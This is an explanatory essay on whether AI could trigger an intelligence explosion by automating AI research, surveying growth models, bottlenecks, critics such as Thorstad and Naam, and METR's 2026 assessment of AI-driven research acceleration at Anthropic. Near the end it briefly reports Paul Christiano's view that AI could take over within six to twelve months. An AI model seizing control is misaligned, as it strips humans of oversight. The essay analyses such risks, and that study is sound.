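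In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson considered what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They compared how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly research effort had grown. Their estimates of *r* ranged from 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Houlden then modelled the speed and size of the explosion in a paper published by Forethought, a research organisation. They assumed that about half of recent AI progress came from extra compute and half from better software. If compute stops growing, software therefore has to improve twice as fast as before to keep overall progress at its old pace.

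*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, has the most careful measurements. Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of research effort, so they counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. They then compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient, to find which values of λ and β fit. The table lists their results with other estimates, including one for computer chess that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho published in 2024.

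| Who | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

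Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges also include values below 1. The estimates rely on a count of language papers, which misses some of the research behind language models. For example, these models use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would include more academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at companies. Measured effort would then have grown more slowly for the same progress, and *r* would be higher. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* could instead be too high, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. If so, *r* would be lower once compute stopped growing.

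Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using OpenAI's staff and spending on compute instead of counts of papers. From late 2022 to 2025, the staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and the spending about 3.7-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research effort and staff for one-third, *r* is about 0.96, much lower than the 1.89 from counting papers.

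Chan and colleagues use the paper-based results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

That λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, although both Ord and Tadepalli define λ as at most 1. The value matters because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would still be about 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

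Forecasters have also tried a method that doesn't start from *r*. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years (as summarised in Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). For the takeoff forecast behind it, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland started with a "superhuman coder" that can do all the engineering in AI research. They estimated how long people without AI would need to get from there to an AI that can do the rest of the research too, then shortened that estimate to allow for AI's help.

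To use invented numbers, if people would need five years for that step and superhuman coders make research five times as fast, the step takes one year. If the next step would take people twenty years, but the new AI researchers make research forty times as fast, it takes six months. The method makes it easy to see where a forecast comes from, and it can account for AIs that are better than any human at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. But nobody can check the estimates of how long each step would take people, because people have never built these AIs.

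### Compute for experiments

Chan and colleagues arrive at 17 months by assuming that nothing slows the research except duplicated effort and exhausted ideas. At least four other things could also slow it: limited compute for experiments, tasks that AI cannot do, data shortages and long training runs.

Researchers have to test a new algorithm before they know whether it works, and tests use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use today, they would spend much of their time waiting to run tests.

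Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect with Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula in which research effort depends on labour and compute, and each input's share of spending indicates its importance. If compute's share is two-thirds, 10% more labour with the same chips adds only about 3% to research effort. All their paper-based estimates of *r* then have to be divided by three. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low for an explosion.

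Other formulas put a firm ceiling on how much AI researchers could speed up software progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses one that includes a number, ρ, for how well labour can replace compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. A 30-fold ceiling would still allow a year of software progress every 12 days, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

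One reader of Davidson's post replied that the ratio of researchers to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude. If the formula were right, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and neither had. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula and moved towards a ρ above −0.2. He found it less persuasive if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than compute in general.

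Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible may depend on how large experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone do not remove this limit, because they improve the experiments and the training runs by the same factor. If small experiments are good enough, the limit largely disappears. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve these predictions or plan each experiment more carefully.

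Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to discover and test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that all but about 2.6-fold of this gain came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. The transformer, for example, helps large systems enormously but small ones only a little.

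Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation. Companies knew they would soon have more chips, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would use them well. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might look for different algorithms. This is plausible, but past data can't show how many of these exist.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Thorstad describes how tasks that resist automation limit the overall speedup. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times as fast. In AI research, the last tenth might be choosing which problem should get a company's chips for a month, or persuading managers to provide them.

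One reply, based on the same arithmetic, is that the limit on the speed-up rises as the human share of the work shrinks. The limit is a hundredfold at 99% automation and a thousandfold at 99.9%, so an explosion depends on whether the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. Davidson and three co-authors found in 2026 that an explosion is possible in principle without complete automation, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks in both software and hardware research fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept the result but note that there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

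AI could also speed up one part of AI research, after which progress would stall. Suppose an AI system needs two programs to run in turn, each taking ten hours, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that program a thousand times as fast, the total falls from 20 hours to slightly more than 10, and further work on the same program saves almost no time. Some parts also have little room to improve. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where people can easily check an improvement.

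### Data and long training runs

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text for training AI is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having a model make many attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on the ones that succeed.

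Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their equations, the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones hardly change. Algorithms and mathematics would then advance rapidly while medicine progressed slowly. The acceleration might soon spread to the broad abilities, though, if the improved AIs discovered a way to learn from far less data.

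Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, so a company that has to finish one before its AI improves can complete at most four rounds a year. Chan and colleagues note that developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model with additional training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner. It is unclear how much time either approach can save.

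Ho and Whitfill point out that the growth equation leaves out waiting time. It implies that if the number of researchers became infinite, software would become infinitely good almost at once. They find it implausible that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could achieve this in five minutes. Jones designed the equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

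### Why growth can be explosive but not infinite

Taken literally, the equation makes *A* infinite in a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes six months, progress is ten times as fast after three and a half years, and *A* becomes infinite less than five months later. Ord wanted to know which feature of the equation causes this, and how growth would behave without it.

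The equation treats improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, improvement comes in rounds. AI researchers design a better system, somebody trains it, and only then does it start work on its successor. Ord proves that *A* can reach infinity by some date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times (the lengths of the rounds) shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
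- The gains from all those rounds add up to infinity.

The condition on time is hard to satisfy because rounds can become arbitrarily short while their total length still grows without limit. Suppose round *n* takes 12/*n* months, so that the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. Ten rounds take almost three years and a hundred take just over five. By any given date AI has completed only a finite number of rounds, so *A* stays finite however large the gain from each one. If each round instead takes half as long as the last (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), infinitely many fit into two years, and *A* becomes infinite even if every round adds only one unit.

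A minimum length for a round therefore rules out reaching infinity in a finite time, whether a training run, an experiment or the time a chip needs to do a calculation sets that minimum. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some rounds can be extremely short, such as when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, but he expects the benefits of those changes to run out unless the underlying model also improves.

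Growth can still be fast when each round takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose every round takes three months and adds the square of the current *A*, starting from 1. *A* grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 at the end of the first year. Three months later it passes 3.2 million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after the first three months. The version with rounds never does, but the difference would matter little to anyone living through it.

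Ord thinks AI is more likely to improve in several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, AI improves at a new steady rate, perhaps many times higher than the old one. Finally, growth slows as the system approaches a limit, which might be the best possible algorithm for current chips or a lack of data on certain subjects. That limit could be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

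This makes an explosion hard to recognise from a few months of figures. If an AI's score grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, under many models it would be heading for infinity. The score could in fact stay finite, although it would multiply about 310 times in a year if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence. He also warns that progress doesn't have to accelerate continually to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

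### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. He doubts only that its intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. He has five objections:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth runs into limited resources and the laws of physics.
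5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power and memory behind it.

Thorstad illustrates how a growth curve can mislead with a 1960 calculation that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if its past growth continued. The curve fitted the data well, but births slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He is right that a good fit to the past is weak evidence of explosive growth to come. Estimates of *r* with ranges from 0.4 to 2.7 would hardly count as extraordinary evidence either.

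How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth would continue until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for something less extreme. In their calculation, a tenfold pace requires about eight or nine doublings of software efficiency. Software could improve that much and then stop improving well before any machine fitted Thorstad's description.

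Thorstad argues that AI researchers cannot escape the problem of exhausted ideas, because it comes from the subject and not from who studies it. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the gains from a larger workforce compound too. In the example with an *r* of 1.5, progress becomes about 110 times as hard over 17 doublings. Meanwhile, the workforce grows 131,000-fold and, after allowing for duplicated effort, contributes about 1,200 times as much, so progress ends up roughly ten times as fast. Exhausted ideas can prevent an explosion only if β is large enough compared with λ.

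I think bottlenecks are his strongest objection, because experiments, data and training runs could slow research even if *r* is well above 1. His evidence on physical limits mostly concerns hardware. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These hardware limits would not stop a software intelligence explosion from starting. But software has limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

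In his last objection, Thorstad compares growth in computing power with the results it produced. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength.

Ord wasn't replying to Thorstad, but his paper contains a good answer, which is that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives odds of about 100 to 1. The same chess programs have therefore improved linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in their odds of winning, and neither is obviously the right scale. Thorstad can fairly ask supporters of an intelligence explosion what exactly is supposed to explode, but the slow rise in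 Elo ratings doesn't rule out an explosion.

### More copies or better ones

A related weakness of the growth equation is that *A* measures efficiency, so doubling it only lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI. Ord says that such a model describes a "labour explosion" and not really an explosion of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

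Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to correct this in October 2026. He observes that in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which he finds implausible. His own model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Doing one of those tasks better counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task.

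An intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same computing power, so each task gets a smaller share. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate *r* for efficiency and for capability, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

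He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two rates gives an *r* for efficiency of 1.07, which is only just high enough, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how much work consists of tasks of each length. On this basis, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half the research, the next three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, 8% and about 3%. After removing the part of the trend that comes from extra compute, he gets an *r* of 3.45 for capability, with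 a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

He then ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Which improves fast enough | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it was the lower of the two in 80% of the runs. Faster growth in time horizons, such as METR reported in November, would therefore change his result less than one might expect.

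Efficiency is also the input that published estimates disagree about most. One study finds that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. Gundlach's results imply a gain of about 9% a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale. When Tadepalli's runs are ranked by growth in efficiency, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

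The model has no limit on compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. But it also doesn't allow AI to automate research completely or to gain much from choosing research directions better than any person could, which may make an explosion look less likely than it should.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. They roughly calculate that for progress to accelerate this way, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, and staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that report, but even if it is accurate,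 productivity rose by an average of only about 9% per point over the period. The latest points may already add more than that average, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

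## 2025 to 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had good reason to doubt the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, because people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating how much time they save.

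In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons.

The phrase "four times as productive" is also vague, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it precisely. By its definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy with no AI and employees who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level in April 2026.

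Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Tom's Hardware reported in June that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. By the third quarter, engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, though research was certainly not going 45 times as fast.

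### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct method is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

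METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main result from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
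| Result with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main result means that in one year Anthropic's models made nearly two years' progress at the old pace. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early models may have scored lower than they deserved, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case comparisons between companies would be misleading.

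METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

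Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says a majority of the evidence it had found most informative was removed. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate therefore rests on the judgement of a small team.

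METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

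Whether the true figure is slightly above or below two matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, in the public version of a document, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

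METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has.

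### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI agents. On the ordinary Epoch index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when "reasoning" models arrived. Developers reward these language models for correct answers, which trains them to work through a problem before responding. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so each company accelerated once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic might have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

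METR may have had evidence against this explanation that it was not free to publish. Some relevant evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its record of pretraining loss on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

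Standard scaling laws predict the opposite. If every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining avoidable error, an error of 100 falls to 90, 81 and then 73, so each step brings a smaller gain. Pretraining also comes before reasoning training, so reasoning training can't directly explain the faster fall. OpenAI thus seems to have had a second acceleration after 2024, around the time agents became much more useful. The figures don't identify the cause, which could include larger training runs, better data and discoveries by AI. The factor of seven also can't be compared with METR's factor of two, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points on a capability index.

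*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by another pseudonymous writer, redraws METR's graph in several ways. The data also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier pace. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. The writer also points out that two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

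In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the public models' scores alone could reflect just a jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so even the lower estimates are higher than some well-informed people expected.

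### From doubled progress to researchers ten times as fast

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. She assumes that compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. That requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.
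2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. **From the first months to now.** Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

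The figure of three in the first step follows if compute and software each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while compute still contributes 1, software has to contribute 3. If software originally contributed twice as much as compute, it needs to go only 2.5 times as fast.

An invented example shows how the third step works. Suppose research becomes twice as hard with each year's worth of progress, and the staff used to double each year, which was just enough to keep up. If two years' worth of progress now happens in one, research becomes four times as hard over that year. The staff still only doubles, so the speed-up from AI must also double, say from sixfold to twelvefold, to keep the pace steady.

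Cotra's tenfold speed-up is the demanding kind that Redwood Research described. She compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would produce a smaller speed-up, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to her answer, but this is weak support given the history of such reports.

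The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. The table applies only the first two steps to several of METR's estimates, under the assumptions that compute and software previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Software must go | Labour must go, if labour and experiments matter equally | Labour must go, if experiments matter twice as much |
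|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 111 times |

A speed-up of 111 times is hard to believe, so if the acceleration is close to 2.9, one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The second step also assumes that AI improves only labour, but AI may make experiments more productive too.

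Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks. Each model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work for all of them so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

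If that advantage applied to all of a company's research, its chips would do the work of 2.3 times as many. Tripling the pace of software progress would then require labour to go about four times as fast, rather than nine. Eight tasks are too few to justify applying the figure so widely. But choosing experiments better would ease the shortage of compute for tests, which is one of the main limits on an intelligence explosion, so the trend matters even if Cotra's tenfold estimate is too high.

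Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, because faster researchers would build AIs that speed them up further. If it did, a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, long the leading defender of gradual change, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano has called for a pause.

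But the third step in Cotra's calculation is also a reason for caution. AI must keep getting more useful just to hold progress at twice the old pace, and even more useful to raise it to three or four times the old pace. A doubled pace could be either the early months of an explosion or a single gain that later fades.

### Research tasks inside the companies

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in ordinary work in October, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

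A success rate of 46% can save a researcher a lot of time if failures are quick to recognise, but much less if checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds half the time. If checking takes ten minutes, the researcher spends an average of 1 hour 40 minutes per task, including redoing the failed half by hand. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is three hours, so the agent saves no time.

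Anthropic instead measures the share of research and development work that Claude leads while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

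The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks such extrapolations confuse handing tasks to AI with automating a whole process, and automating a process with speeding up progress. He points to software engineering. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, and they release products somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. Anthropic's chart also has a higher level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, and the share at that level was still 0%.

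METR's results address part of this objection, because they measure progress in the models rather than the number of tasks that people delegate. But they don't show that the human work between tasks will shrink, and even a small amount of work that never shrinks would eventually limit the whole process.

### Why Naam expects no explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that as ideas become harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly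 underestimated it.

Naam's estimate is more pessimistic than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two but relies on the staff reports that they doubted. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against that claim but not against his main one, because a loop can speed up research without being strong enough to sustain itself.

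In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared what benchmarks predict with how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Naam measured performance by the length of task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

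Extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies OpenAI's agents could reliably complete only tasks that take people about 12 minutes. Yet they finished nearly half of the tasks that take people ten to twenty times as long. Their main weakness is therefore reliability, which matters a great deal in projects with many steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 11% of the time, unless someone corrects its mistakes.

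Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving. If AI's horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, and the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, the real-work horizon would lag by about 20 months but grow just as fast. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and some failures may have been on tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection he discusses. He also had hardly any data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration,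 and he calls its redactions irresponsible.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in November 2026 that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive. If a company doubles its pace by spending five times as much, each unit costs two and a half times as much. Doubling the pace three more times at the same rate would multiply spending by another 125. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company pays less than list price for its own models, but it could have used those models' chips to serve customers or run experiments.

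METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in other spending, such as on staff or the compute that runs AI researchers. Rising costs wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion if AI made each dollar of research productive enough to compensate. But they would make the acceleration depend on investors, who can change their minds faster than algorithms improve.

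### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of work AI research resembles. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research has similar advantages. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything and says that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he argues that an AI needs only to become very good at AI research, because it could then compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be more generally capable.

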